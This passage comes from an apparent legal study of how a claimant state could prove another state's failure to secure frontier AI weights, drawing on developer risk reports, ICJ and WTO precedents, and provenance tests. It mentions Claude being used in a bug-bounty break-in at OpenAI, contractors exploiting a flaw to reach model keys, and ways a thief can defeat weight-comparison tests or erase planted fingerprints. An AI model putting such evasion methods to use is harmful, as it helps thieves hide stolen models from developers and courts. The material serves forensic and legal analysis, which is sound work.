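Developers' own documents are the most detailed public evidence. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering events up to mid-July. According to a security blogger's commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an appendix on weight security describes the company's protections as designed to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The appendix treats sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, as out of scope. Anthropic adds that no leading developer, itself included, meets the higher standard of protecting against them.

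A court would probably believe this, because a company has little reason to invent weaknesses. But the rule in *Nicaragua* covers only those who represent a state, so the passage is an admission by Anthropic, not by the United States. It is also less damaging than it looks, because a company may want to appear candid or to persuade a government to help pay for better security. A respondent could also use the statement that nobody meets the bar to argue that it was no laxer than any other government. The claimant would answer that if every company falls short, a government had more reason to step in.

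A court would be more cautious about statements in the same document that favour the company. One concerns contractors at data-labelling firms who exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, after the route had been open for several weeks, and that nobody took any weights. The claim that nobody took weights may well be true, but a claimant would want to see the logs, since the company had not noticed the intrusion itself.

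There is little outside checking to make up for this. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that can request an external review of the document had not done so. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found external reviews across the industry "far from independent".

To get from the company to the state, the claimant could use the report in three ways:

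- **As proof of what was public.** From 14 August 2026, any official could read that the company did not claim to withstand capable state attackers. If that official also knew the model was dangerous, the government had the mismatch between danger and security in front of it.
- **As a guide to what a regulator should have requested.** Anthropic lists ten controls on access to weights, such as limits on outgoing data and approval by two people. The blogger reports that it blacked out caveats on six of them without identifying which six. A government that obtained the full text knew the caveats, and one that never asked for it has to explain why.
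- **As a measure of promises.** METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' published policies commit them to securing weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves as models become more dangerous. A regulator can compare the promise with the practice without writing any standard of its own.

Public evidence helps little if the public has hardly heard of the stolen model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that the company had no plans to release. Anthropic was less confident about the model's risks than in earlier reports because its tests no longer registered improvements. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* argues that outsiders see so little of how companies use such models that regular risk reports may be one of the few ways to catch problems early. A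 court may therefore have the least public evidence about the weights most worth stealing.

### Break-ins by outside researchers

In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude, a rival company's AI model. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) presents the episode as a sign of how vulnerable the leading developers are. Rao (2026) points out in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that the break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme.

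A successful break-in is better evidence than an expert's opinion that one is possible, much as the night test at Saranda in *Corfu Channel* was better evidence than the naval experts' first report from The Hague. The researchers who broke in have direct knowledge and probably kept records. They could also testify in person, which the ICJ prefers. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), it criticised both states for presenting scientists as counsel, because the other side could not question them as it could question experts or witnesses.

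The break-in proves less than the headlines suggest. An intruder who gets into a company has not necessarily reached its weights, which may sit behind further barriers. The flaw existed on a particular date and may have been fixed soon afterwards. A firm that sells security testing also gains from publicity. OpenAI could even cite the episode in its own defence, because taking part in a bug-hunting programme is something a careful company would do.

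The break-in is even weaker evidence against the United States. It would matter if the researchers or the company had told a federal agency, or if an agency had read about it and made no inquiry. Otherwise, it shows only that the danger existed. In an earlier incident, in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology. The New York Times reported the following year that the company had not told the FBI because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. A court that accepted this report would have good evidence that there was a lapse at the company and that the government did not hear about it from the company.

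### Inquiries, investigators and sworn statements

Courts put the most trust in public evidence gathered by people with professional experience of questioning witnesses. In *Armed Activities*, the ICJ gave special attention to evidence from the Porter Commission, which Uganda had set up to investigate the plundering of the Congo's resources. A judge led the commission, and experienced judges cross-examined witnesses who had taken part in the events. The Court then used the commission's findings against Uganda.

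A national inquiry into a stolen model could produce the same kind of record. Officials would have to say under oath when they first heard that the developer was vulnerable, which the claimant could hardly find out any other way. Governments may prefer a confidential review for that reason. No such inquiry, national or international, exists into an AI developer's weight security.

*The Gambia v. Myanmar* shows what an international body can contribute. In Bosnia's case the ICJ could rely on the findings of an international criminal tribunal, but Adnan points out that it had no such findings for Myanmar. Much of the argument was therefore about UN investigators, whom Myanmar had refused to let into the country. The Court discussed third-party fact-finding in paragraphs 97 to 120, dealing separately with the UN Fact-Finding Mission and the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM).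 The IIMM reports that the judges gave considerable weight to its material, which included witness statements and analytical reports.

Reports by campaign groups met more resistance at the hearings in January 2026. Fortify Rights (2026), whose reports The Gambia had cited, recounts that The Gambia asked for the reports to be given "substantial weight" because they agreed with satellite images and survivors' testimony, while Myanmar's counsel wanted them treated as hearsay. Courthouse News quotes Myanmar's lead counsel, Christopher Staker, warning that one cannot simply assume that a report supports the fact for which a party cites it. His warning also applies to think-tank papers about AI, whose footnotes often lead to another paper and eventually to a newspaper story based on two anonymous sources.

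If Anthropic is right that RAND's reviewers had no access to its systems, they were in a position somewhat like the UN investigators'. A report written without access can still have value. But the UN investigators could interview refugees and examine satellite images of burnt villages. An outside reviewer of an AI developer has no comparable way to check storage permissions, and so depends much more on insiders.

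Those insiders may also give written statements, and the ICJ has been fairly clear about what makes them persuasive. In *Nicaragua v. Honduras* (2007), it said it would consider whether the writer had an interest in the outcome, whether the statement described facts or opinions, and whether it was made at the time of the events. In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), it criticized police interview records that the interviewees had not signed. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, it dealt with written statements separately from oral testimony, in paragraphs 89 to 96.

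Suppose a security engineer emails a regulator in March to report that former contractors can still read the weights, and someone steals them in June. The email would carry weight because it predates the dispute, comes from someone with direct knowledge and reached the state. An affidavit that the same engineer signs two years later, after the claimant's lawyers have found her, would carry much less, even if it were longer and better organised. If she had left the company on bad terms, the respondent would raise that against both documents, but it could not argue that she wrote the email for the lawsuit.

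### What disclosure laws reveal

Several laws now require the largest developers to disclose some information about the security of their models. These laws matter as evidence mainly because officials receive that information, although most of it does not reach the public.

| Law | What bears on weights | Who receives it | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published framework that covers how the developer secures unreleased weights, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | The public receives the framework, and the state's emergency services office receives the incident reports | Trade secrets and security details that the developer removes, and the incident reports |
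| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | The public and a state office | Probably much the same |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers, from 2028 | Depends on the document | Auditors' working papers, normally |
| The EU's AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity for the riskiest general-purpose models, and reports of serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Most of the file, since the Commission must protect confidential information |

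How a reporting rule defines an incident matters more than its deadline. SB 53 lists the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only where it results in death or bodily injury. A developer could therefore have a dangerous model stolen and, at least under that heading, have nothing to report until someone was hurt. The EU's voluntary code of practice is closer to what a claimant needs, because companies that sign it agree to make a first report within five days of a serious security breach, including one in which weights are taken out of the company. But those reports go to the European Commission, so they would show only what the Commission knew, and an American developer's home government might know nothing about the breach.

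Under international law, the conduct of a federation's component units counts as the conduct of the federation. If California's emergency services office had received a report about a developer, the claimant would therefore argue that the United States had received it. The respondent would reply that a state emergency office has no power to counter foreign spies. That is a reasonable point about the office's powers but a less convincing one about its knowledge, since it could have called the FBI.

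Less is publicly known about the US government's own arrangements. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework. The framework suggests that federal officials may know quite well how dangerous particular models are. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials also check how the companies store the weights, so a claimant could only guess that they do.

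An existing law can help either side. The claimant can use it to show that the state recognised the danger, had the power to act, and had an office that should have learned of the problem. The respondent can point to it as a reasonable step that many governments have not taken. *Pulp Mills* suggests how a court might choose between these readings. In paragraph 197, the ICJ said that due diligence requires appropriate rules and also "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", including the monitoring of private operators. A government with a modest law and records of follow-up letters is therefore better placed than one with a stronger law that nobody has used.

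The law may also limit what officials should have known. If a legislature decided that developers need not report a theft until it injures someone, officials who heard nothing were not ignoring their own rules. The claimant would then have to challenge the legislature's choice, which is possible, but judges are likely to be more reluctant to second-guess a statute than an official's failure to answer a letter.

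### beoutQ, the pirate broadcaster

The closest precedent for a state that ignored a private wrongdoer involves pirated sports television. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia and several other countries cut relations with Qatar. Saudi Arabia also moved to shut beIN out of its market. beIN is a Qatari company that held exclusive rights to broadcast many of the world's biggest sports competitions in the region. Within months a pirate service called beoutQ was carrying beIN's channels under its own logo, first online and then by satellite.

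Qatar complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) under TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. Article 61 of TRIPS requires members to provide for criminal procedures and penalties "to be applied" at least to wilful copyright piracy on a commercial scale. A three-member panel gave its decision, *Saudi Arabia* (2020), on 16 June 2020. The panel had to decide whether people under Saudi jurisdiction were running beoutQ and whether the authorities had failed to act against them, but it did not have to find that the Saudi state ran beoutQ itself.

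Much of the evidence was public or came from private companies. The panel examined five kinds:

1. **Correspondence** about the piracy, which showed that the Saudi authorities had heard the complaints.
2. **Promotion by prominent Saudis.** TorrentFreak's *WTO* quotes the panel's view that a series of tweets foreshadowed "a substitute for beIN's operations" in the Saudi market, and that some supported setting up a pirate channel.
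3. **Signs that beoutQ was aimed at Saudi viewers.**
4. **Transmission by Arabsat,** a satellite operator based in Riyadh.
5. **The involvement of Selevision,** a media company that Qatar linked to the service.

For technical evidence about the satellite, Qatar relied on reports by specialist companies, including Cisco and Nagra, which had traced beoutQ's signal to Arabsat's frequencies. MarkMonitor, a firm that tracks online piracy, reached the same conclusion in a study for several football bodies. Arabsat denied carrying the channels. A court might have discounted any one of the companies because they had a commercial connection to the fight against piracy, but several teams had measured the same signal. Experts overcome the single-source problem by examining the original evidence themselves instead of relying on each other's reports.

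Saudi Arabia did little to dispute the facts. It refused to interact with Qatar and relied mainly on a security exception in TRIPS, although it asked for confirmation that one of Qatar's exhibits was authentic. The panel found prima facie evidence that individuals or entities under Saudi jurisdiction operated beoutQ. According to IRIS Legal Observations' *WTO*, the panel concluded that Saudi Arabia had breached Article 61 by not providing for criminal procedures and penalties to be applied to beoutQ.

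It also found that Saudi measures had kept beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers to enforce its rights, but it excused them under the security exception. Having cut relations with Qatar, Saudi Arabia could plausibly say that keeping Qatari companies away from Saudi lawyers protected its security. That argument did not cover its failure to prosecute the pirate broadcaster beoutQ, since a prosecution would not have required anyone to deal with Qataris. A government that invokes national security to explain why it left an AI developer alone could face a similar objection, because it could have inspected the developer and kept the inspections secret.

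*Saudi Arabia found in breach of World Trade Organization obligations*, published by Qatar's Ministry of Commerce and Industry, says that Saudi Arabia had refused to act against beoutQ and had actively promoted it. Saudi Gazette instead led with the panel's acceptance that there was an emergency in international relations, and reported the government's position that it punishes piracy where credible evidence is available. A respondent in a weights case might well invoke the same condition. The beoutQ panel in effect found letters, tweets and signal measurements credible enough to require action.

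The case is most useful for a weights claim because Qatar won without a leaked order or a confession. Qatar relied on complaints that had reached the authorities, technical work that others could repeat, and the fact that the wrongdoer operated openly. The respondent offered no competing account of the facts. A claimant in a weights case could build a file in the same way.

A state complaining about stolen AI weights would have trouble matching parts of Qatar's case over beoutQ. Anyone with a dish can receive a satellite broadcast, so Qatar's experts needed no permission to measure it, but outsiders can't see a developer's internal defences. beoutQ also ran for about two years, which gave the Saudi authorities plenty of time to respond, whereas a thief can copy weights in far less time. And beoutQ did the pirating itself, while a careless developer only fails to prevent a theft. The precedent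 fits better if the respondent state lets someone on its territory openly sell access to a stolen model, ignores the complaints and prosecutes nobody.

The panel report also has limited legal authority. Article 61 is a specific promise about criminal enforcement, and there is no equivalent for AI weights. Saudi Arabia appealed on 28 July 2020, and antidumping.vn's *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures* (2020) explains that the WTO could not adopt the report until the appeal ended, but its Appellate Body had no members available to hear the appeal. Qatar and Saudi Arabia ended the dispute in 2022, after restoring relations, and the report never became binding. The ICJ could still consult it for its reasoning, as it could any careful decision by another tribunal.

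## Proving that the weights were taken

Unlike Qatar in the beoutQ case, a state that suspects a theft of weights has no broadcast to measure. Copying leaves the developer's files unchanged, and the claimant cannot get the most direct evidence, a log of a very large transfer out of the storage system. The claimant therefore has to begin with the stolen copy, if it can find one.

### What a claimant might hold

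The claimant's police might, with luck, seize a server containing the model's files or buy the files from someone selling them online. But the claimant would probably more often find only an online service whose answers resemble the model's. It could send prompts to the service but not inspect the weights.

Unaltered files are easy to match. A computer can reduce any file to a short code, called a hash, which changes if even a single number in the file changes. If the developer's file and the seized file have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical, and the developer can show this without revealing its weights. But a thief may alter the model for ordinary reasons, for example by compressing it to run on cheaper machines, fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) or merging it with another model. Any of these alterations changes the hash, so the claimant then needs a provenance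 test, which estimates whether one model derives from another.

The respondent will also ask where the seized files came from. If the claimant's spies have ever been inside the developer's network, the respondent can suggest that those spies took the copy. The claimant would want a record of who found the files and when, and of the files' hash that day.

### Comparing the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for cases where experts have both sets of weights. The test relies on the random numbers from which training starts. Two models that started from different random numbers count as independent, even if their developers used the same data. A model fine-tuned from another inherits that model's starting point, so the two are not independent.

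Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculating elements whose order is arbitrary. Shuffling them properly does not change the model's answers, but ordinary training leaves them in place, so their order can reveal a shared origin. The test works as follows:

1. Take the same layer from both models and pair each unit in one with a unit in the other, so that the weights of the pairs are as similar as possible overall.
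2. Look at the order of the pairs. If one model derives from the other, unit 1 will tend to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models are independent, the order will be random.
3. Measure the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, *r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*h*(*h*² − 1)). Here *h* is the number of units, and *d* is the gap between a unit's position in one model and its partner's position in the other. The result is 1 for identical orders and close to 0 for random ones.
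4. Convert *r* into a p-value, which is the probability of agreement at least this strong if the models were independent. Then combine the p-values from all the layers.

Zhu and colleagues tried this test on the 210 pairs formed by 21 public models, and it identified all 69 related pairs. When they compared Meta's Llama 2 with four of its descendants, the p-values were too small for the software to represent (below about 10⁻³⁰⁸). For four unrelated models, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The expert sets the false-positive rate by choosing the threshold. If a match requires a p-value below one in a million, about one unrelated pair in a million will match by accident.

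That guarantee depends on assumptions about the training of only one of the two models, so the developer's own records can support it and nobody has to trust the thief. A tiny p-value excludes one explanation, that the models began separately, but it does not give the probability that the respondent is blameless.

Fine-tuning does little to weaken the test. One model derived from Llama 2 still matched it after training on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the original amount. But a thief can defeat the test by shuffling the copied model's hidden units, which doesn't change its answers.

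Zhu and colleagues therefore add a second test. They conjecture that a thief who shuffles one of two sets of weights in a layer must shuffle the other in the same way to keep the model working. The test pairs the two models' units twice, once with each set, and checks whether the pairings agree. Shuffling does not disturb that agreement. The p-values were almost zero for every related pair of models, even after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch. For the 141 unrelated pairs, they were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. But this pattern has only been observed, not proven, and the respondent's expert would say that 141 pairs cannot establish a false-positive rate of one in a million.

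Merging causes a different difficulty because the suspect model then has several parents. *AttnDiff* (2026), which compares models by their internal attention patterns, warns that merged models carry mixed fingerprints that are harder to trace to every source. Its similarity scores stayed above 0.95 for three models that others had made by combining weights. But a respondent could still argue that the match came from another parent.

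### Comparing the answers

If the claimant has found only an online service, it has to compare answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, do this with random prompts whose continuation is hard to guess:

1. Send the same prompts to both models and record the next token that each produces.
2. Calculate the share of prompts on which they agree.
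3. Calculate how often the suspect agrees with each of several control models, which have similar abilities but are not its ancestors.
4. For each control, use a z-test, a standard way of comparing two proportions, to check whether the suspected source agrees with the suspect significantly more often than the control does.
5. Report a match only if the source beats every control, after a correction that keeps the overall risk of a chance result at 5%.

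The researchers tested the method on more than 600 public models. With 3,000 prompts, it found 80–90% of the models that derived from another, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct. When the researchers named one suspected parent in advance, as a claimant would, nearly all the reported matches were correct.

The 5% covers only the chance of an unlucky choice of prompts. Two models may also agree because their developers used similar data or built them for the same job, and using more prompts made this problem worse by picking up fainter resemblances. The controls matter even more. With only four controls chosen at random from a varied collection, fewer than one in ten reported matches were correct, so a respondent's expert should probably examine the controls first.

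*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for mistakes that a suspect model shares with the source model. Its test uses 40 multiple-choice questions, chosen from 3,000, that the source model answers wrongly but consistently and confidently, and to which an unrelated model tends not to give the same wrong answer. It then counts how often the suspect model gives the source's wrong answers when the options are reordered. In one example, a related model gave the source's answer on 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model did so on 10.

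Across 770 pairs of models, *Stemma* detected 87.8% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the best of four older methods detected 19.4%. How strongly a match supports the claim depends on how the claimant found the suspect service. Suppose the claimant tests 500 online services, one of which runs the stolen model. About five innocent services will also match, so a match picked at random from that search is more likely to be wrong than right. If an informant had instead pointed to one service, and the court already put the probability that it ran the stolen model at 50%, a match would raise that probability to about 99%.

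Both methods assume that the suspect model's operator is not trying to evade detection. Heavy fine-tuning can erase enough of the resemblance to hide a real descendant, and an operator who expects the test can deliberately alter the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest private question sets as a partial remedy. The experiments also used small models, with at most 14 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their score as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement, and a respondent would certainly quote that warning.

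### Marks that a developer plants in advance

A developer can make a stolen model easier to recognize by training a secret response into it before the theft. Some of these planted fingerprints are much harder to remove than others. *DNF* (2026) reports experiments in which two rounds of fine-tuning removed one kind completely and left another fully intact. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes a newer kind that can survive model merging. When the marked model made up 40% of the merged one, researchers could still read the fingerprint in every test, across three model families and four merging methods. But *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes tools for erasing planted fingerprints while preserving a model's abilities.

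If the fingerprint is missing, the claimant loses one piece of evidence, but its absence doesn't settle whether the model was derived from the stolen weights. A surviving fingerprint is hard to explain away, because an unrelated model would be unlikely to give the same strange response to a secret prompt. The developer would have to prove that it planted the fingerprint before the theft, perhaps by having deposited a sealed description with a neutral body.

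### Who supplies the original

All these tests require some access to the original model. If the developer sells access to it, the claimant can send the random prompts used by Nikolić and colleagues to the public service. *Stemma* needs the original model's internal scores for each possible answer, which the claimant usually has to request from the developer. Comparing weights requires a copy of the original model's weights.

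If a model was never released, its developer may be the only possible source of evidence. A foreign safety institute that tested the model might have kept some of the model's answers, though probably under a promise of confidentiality. The developer may want to expose the thief, but it may not want to publicize a breach or help a foreign state sue the developer's own government.

But the developer need not hand the weights to the claimant. Experts appointed by the court could run the comparison on the developer's premises and report only the p-value. The developer could also let experts from both sides choose the settings before they see any results. If separate teams repeated the test, the court would have something like the independent measurements that helped Qatar.

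### Other explanations for a match

In the Corfu Channel case, the judges concluded that the minefield had caused the explosions, partly because they could rule out floating mines. A claimant who suspects that a model was built from stolen weights has more alternatives to rule out.

| Explanation | Would the weights match? | Would the answers match? | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
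| Distillation | No, if the copying model had its own random start | Quite possibly | A comparison of weights, or records of mass queries |
| Independent training | No | Usually not, but similar data can mislead | A comparison of weights |
| A shared open ancestor | Yes | Quite possibly | Comparing both models with the ancestor |
| An authorised transfer | Yes | Yes | Licences, contracts and delivery records |
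| A leak from a host or contractor abroad | Yes | Yes | Records of who held which version |

When the claimant has only a model's answers, the most obvious alternative explanation to copied weights is distillation. *Stemma* counts a distilled model as related to its source, so a match in that test cannot separate copied weights from copied answers. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent, which makes their test much more useful for separating the two. *AttnDiff* reports on a model that combined one parent's weights with training on the outputs of two others. A direct comparison of weights scored almost 1 for the parent that supplied weights and almost 0 for the other two.

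Distillation is also common enough for a court to take it seriously as an alternative explanation. American agencies have accused six Chinese firms of it, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Townsend's *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (2026) reports that the security firm Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that let researchers move reasoning traces, the working a model produces before it answers, between models. That could make distillation cheaper. If the respondent shows that a rival trained its model on such outputs, the claim over stolen weights fails, even if the claimant objects to the distillation.

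Experts can rule out independent training more easily if they have the weights. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Their tests found no clear match between the models. But the lowest p-value from the second test was 0.027, which many scientists would call significant, so a court should require a much lower p-value before it rules out independent training.

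A genuine match between two models can have an innocent explanation. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, the Mistral model that leaked in 2024, derives from Llama 2. But Meta had published Llama 2's weights, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, openly said his company had built on them. If the respondent's developer and the makers of the suspect model both started from a public model, the claimant must show that the suspect model also contains changes the developer made later and kept private.

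A respondent may say instead that the developer licensed the weights to whoever was running them. Since a party normally has to prove the facts it alleges, the respondent should have to produce the licence. This defence would be harder to answer if the developer had sent copies to many customers and one of them had passed the weights on.

### The route out

Even a perfect match proves only that the suspect model came from the developer's model, not which building, account or country the copy was taken from. If the developer keeps identical copies of the weights on its own servers in the respondent's territory and on a cloud company's machines in a third state, comparing weights or answers cannot show which copy the thief took.

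The route matters because the claim concerns one government's oversight. If the weights were taken from the third state, the respondent's failure to inspect the developer's offices may have made no difference, and a warning about an account at those offices would be irrelevant. The claimant could reasonably argue that the respondent should have controlled where the developer sent its weights, but would have to prove that the respondent knew, or should have known, about the foreign host.

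Corfu Channel is only partly helpful here. Britain won without identifying who laid the mines, so a claimant may be able to win without naming the thief. But the mines were in Albanian waters, so nobody had to work out which state controlled the place where they lay.

Differences between copies can help show where and when the weights were taken. A developer may keep several versions of a model, such as an unfinished one on its research servers and a compressed one at a cloud host. If the stolen copy matches a version that existed in only one place, that is good evidence of the route. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* mentions a method of embedding tens of thousands of different fingerprints, and a developer could use something similar to mark each recipient's copy. The version also establishes the earliest possible date of the theft. If the developer finished it in March,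 a thief could not have taken it in February, but could have taken it from an old backup in June. The claimant needs these dates to show that its warning arrived before the theft.

### The public record in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder stole the weights of a frontier model, which RAND defines as one at least as capable as the most advanced of its time. The LLaMA leak in 2023 and the Mistral leak in 2024 apparently began with people who had permission to use the models, rather than with break-ins at the developers. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers before someone posted it online, and Mensch blamed the Mistral leak on an employee of an early customer.

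The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. A developer may never notice that someone copied a file, or may notice and have no legal duty to disclose it. The immediate problem for a claimant is that researchers have developed these tests largely on public models whose ancestry they already knew. A respondent could fairly ask how well they would work on a much larger secret model that a thief had spent a year disguising.

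## Using intelligence without revealing its sources

The best proof of what a government knew is often secret, such as a minister's phone call or a regulator's internal memo. A claimant state may have intercepted the call or received a photograph of the memo from an agent. If it shows this evidence to the court, the respondent will see it too and may work out how the claimant got it. The respondent can then change its phones or arrest the agent. Many governments would rather lose a lawsuit than lose such a source, so the judges may never see the intelligence that could win a case over AI weights.

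### What the Court's rules allow

The Rules of the International Court of Justice have no procedure for evidence that only the judges may see. The other side gets a copy of whatever a party files, and the Rules leave few ways round this:

- A party may annex only the relevant extracts of a document, but it must deposit the whole document in the Court's Registry unless it is already published (Article 50).
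- The other party may comment on any document produced late, and nobody may refer at the hearings to the contents of an unpublished document that neither side has produced (Article 56).
- Before the hearings, each side gives the names, nationalities and places of residence of its witnesses, and the other side gets a copy (Article 57).

Closed hearings keep evidence from the public but not from the respondent. Article 59 lets the Court or the parties exclude the public, and Article 53 lets the Court decide, after asking the parties, whether anyone else may read the pleadings. In January 2026 the judges heard witnesses in private in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, but Myanmar, as a party, could still take part. These rules would help a claimant that worries about journalists or the thief reading its evidence, but not one that needs to protect an agent in the respondent's ministry.

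Showing the evidence to the judges alone would be a large change. *The value of public hearings*, an article on the Court's procedure, lists equality between the parties among the core values of a fair process, and a state that cannot read the evidence against it can hardly answer it. There is also a practical obstacle, because one of the judges reading the intercept would normally be the respondent's national or its nominee. Under Article 31 of the Statute, a party with no judge of its nationality on the bench may choose one for the case, as Albania chose Ečer. Judges must keep their deliberations secret, but few intelligence agencies would rely on that rule to protect an agent's life.

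Two states that went to arbitration could write their own rules on secret evidence, but the respondent would have little reason to agree to rules that could make it lose the case because of documents it cannot read.

### Leads, summaries and official witnesses

The safest method is to use intelligence only to find other proof. Suppose the claimant learns from an intercepted call that an auditor wrote to the ministry in March about a developer's security. It can look for the letter through a former employee of the auditor, a parliamentary question or a freedom-of-information request, and file whatever it finds without mentioning the call. The judges can then weigh the letter like any other document.

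This works only if the proof exists somewhere the claimant can lawfully obtain it. Even asking for it can reveal the source. If the claimant requests "the auditor's letter of 11 March" and only four people know about that letter, the respondent will know where to start looking for the source. A request for all correspondence with auditors that spring reveals much less, though the respondent can more easily object that it is too broad.

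Using intelligence only as a lead can also hide evidence that helps the other side. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court gathered some 200 documents for the trial of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, on condition that they not show them to the defence. Some of the documents might have helped him. The judges halted the case in June 2008 and lifted the stay only after the providers, mainly the United Nations, relaxed their terms. The ICJ does not impose an equivalent duty of disclosure on the parties, so a claimant could file the auditor's letter while withholding an intercept in which the minister orders an inspection. That would be a serious risk, because the intercept could later leak.

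If the claimant finds no other proof, it can file sanitised intelligence, usually as a summary. If it writes the summary as a new document, Article 50 does not oblige it to deposit the original report. But, as with a notice, the most useful details often expose the source. The statement "On 4 March the deputy minister told two colleagues that the developer could not keep out a criminal gang" would be excellent evidence, but it would also give the respondent three people to investigate. A vaguer statement, such as "By spring, senior officials were aware of weaknesses", would protect the source but prove very little, because the judges could not tell which officials knew, what they knew, or whether they knew before the theft.

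A summary also hides how reliable the source was. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. His main source was an Iraqi defector known as Curveball, whose story had reached Washington through German intelligence. Curveball later admitted making it up. Powell had been careful about what he included, but his audience had no way to test the story. Judges reading a summary of intelligence about an AI regulator would have no way to test it either.

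The claimant could instead call an official to state what its agencies concluded. It would have to choose someone whose name it can reveal to the respondent, usually a senior official rather than the officer who ran the agent. The respondent's lawyers could ask how the agencies knew, and the official could refuse to answer, as British witnesses did about the XCU orders in the Corfu Channel case. Each refusal would give the judges less reason to believe the rest of the testimony. An official who has only read reports is giving hearsay, as Kovacic was about the minelaying, even if the reports are much better than those Kovacic relied on. A diplomat who delivered a warning in person is a stronger witness because she can describe what she did herself.

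Of these methods, only using intelligence as a lead is likely to produce evidence that a court would give full weight. Summaries and official witnesses are better used for points that other evidence already supports. For example, if later documents show that a ministry knew something, a summary or witness could help establish the month it found out.

### Passing the secret to an independent body

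A state can also give its intelligence to an international body, which checks the information and reports in its own name. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has done this with member states' intelligence on Syria and Iran.

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building near Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The United States gave the IAEA its intelligence on the building only in April 2008, and the Agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, complained about the delay because the bombing and Syria's clearing of the site had made checking much harder. Inspectors visited in June 2008 and took samples containing particles of processed uranium, which Syria said came from the Israeli missiles. Syria then refused them further access. In May 2011 the Agency concluded that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared, and the following month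 its governing board referred Syria to the Security Council. By then the case rested on the uranium particles the inspectors had found as well as on the American intelligence.

The dispute with Iran went less smoothly. From 2005 American officials showed the Agency documents on suspected weapons research, reportedly from a laptop that had belonged to an Iranian. Iran called them forgeries and asked for copies. In 2008 the Agency reported that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and was not allowed to give Iran copies. Iran could therefore say, with some justification, that it had no fair chance to answer. In 2011 the Agency published a long annex based on intelligence from more than ten member states, its own inquiries and information from Iran, and judged the material credible overall. In its final assessment, in December 2015, it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated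 effort relevant to developing a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003.

The Agency has handled intelligence best when inspectors could use it to decide where to look. In 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took samples there the next year and found uranium particles that Iran could not credibly explain. Anyone who distrusted the Israeli tip could still accept this evidence, because the inspectors had collected it themselves.

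If an organisation like the IAEA supervised AI security, a claimant could tell it which developer to inspect and later rely on its report. Article 69 of the ICJ's Rules lets the Court ask a public international organisation for relevant information, and lets the organisation volunteer it. But the article covers only organisations of states, so it would not cover a think tank or a company that audits AI developers. No organisation of states sends inspectors to check how developers store their weights. The European Commission perhaps comes closest, because it can evaluate general-purpose models and demand information from the companies that offer them in the EU. But it must protect the companies' confidential information, and it is far from able to inspect every developer a claimant might worry about.

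Even if states created such a body, its inspectors could confirm more easily that a developer's security was weak than that a minister knew about it. They can test a storage system, but they have no similar test for what someone heard at a meeting.

### Tribunals with special procedures

Other courts have developed more protection for secrets than the ICJ has.

| Procedure | What it protects | What the other side can see |
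|---|---|---|
| Rule 70 of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia | Information that a state gives prosecutors in confidence, and its origin | Anything used as evidence, but not necessarily how the state obtained it |
| Article 72 of the International Criminal Court's Statute | Information whose disclosure a state believes would harm its national security | Whatever the state and the court agree on, such as a summary or a redacted copy |
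| WTO procedures for business secrets | Prices, contracts and other commercial details | All of it, but only through approved people |
| Article 105 of the EU General Court's rules | Information that affects the security of the EU or its members | Sometimes only a summary, and the judges may rely on the rest if strictly necessary |

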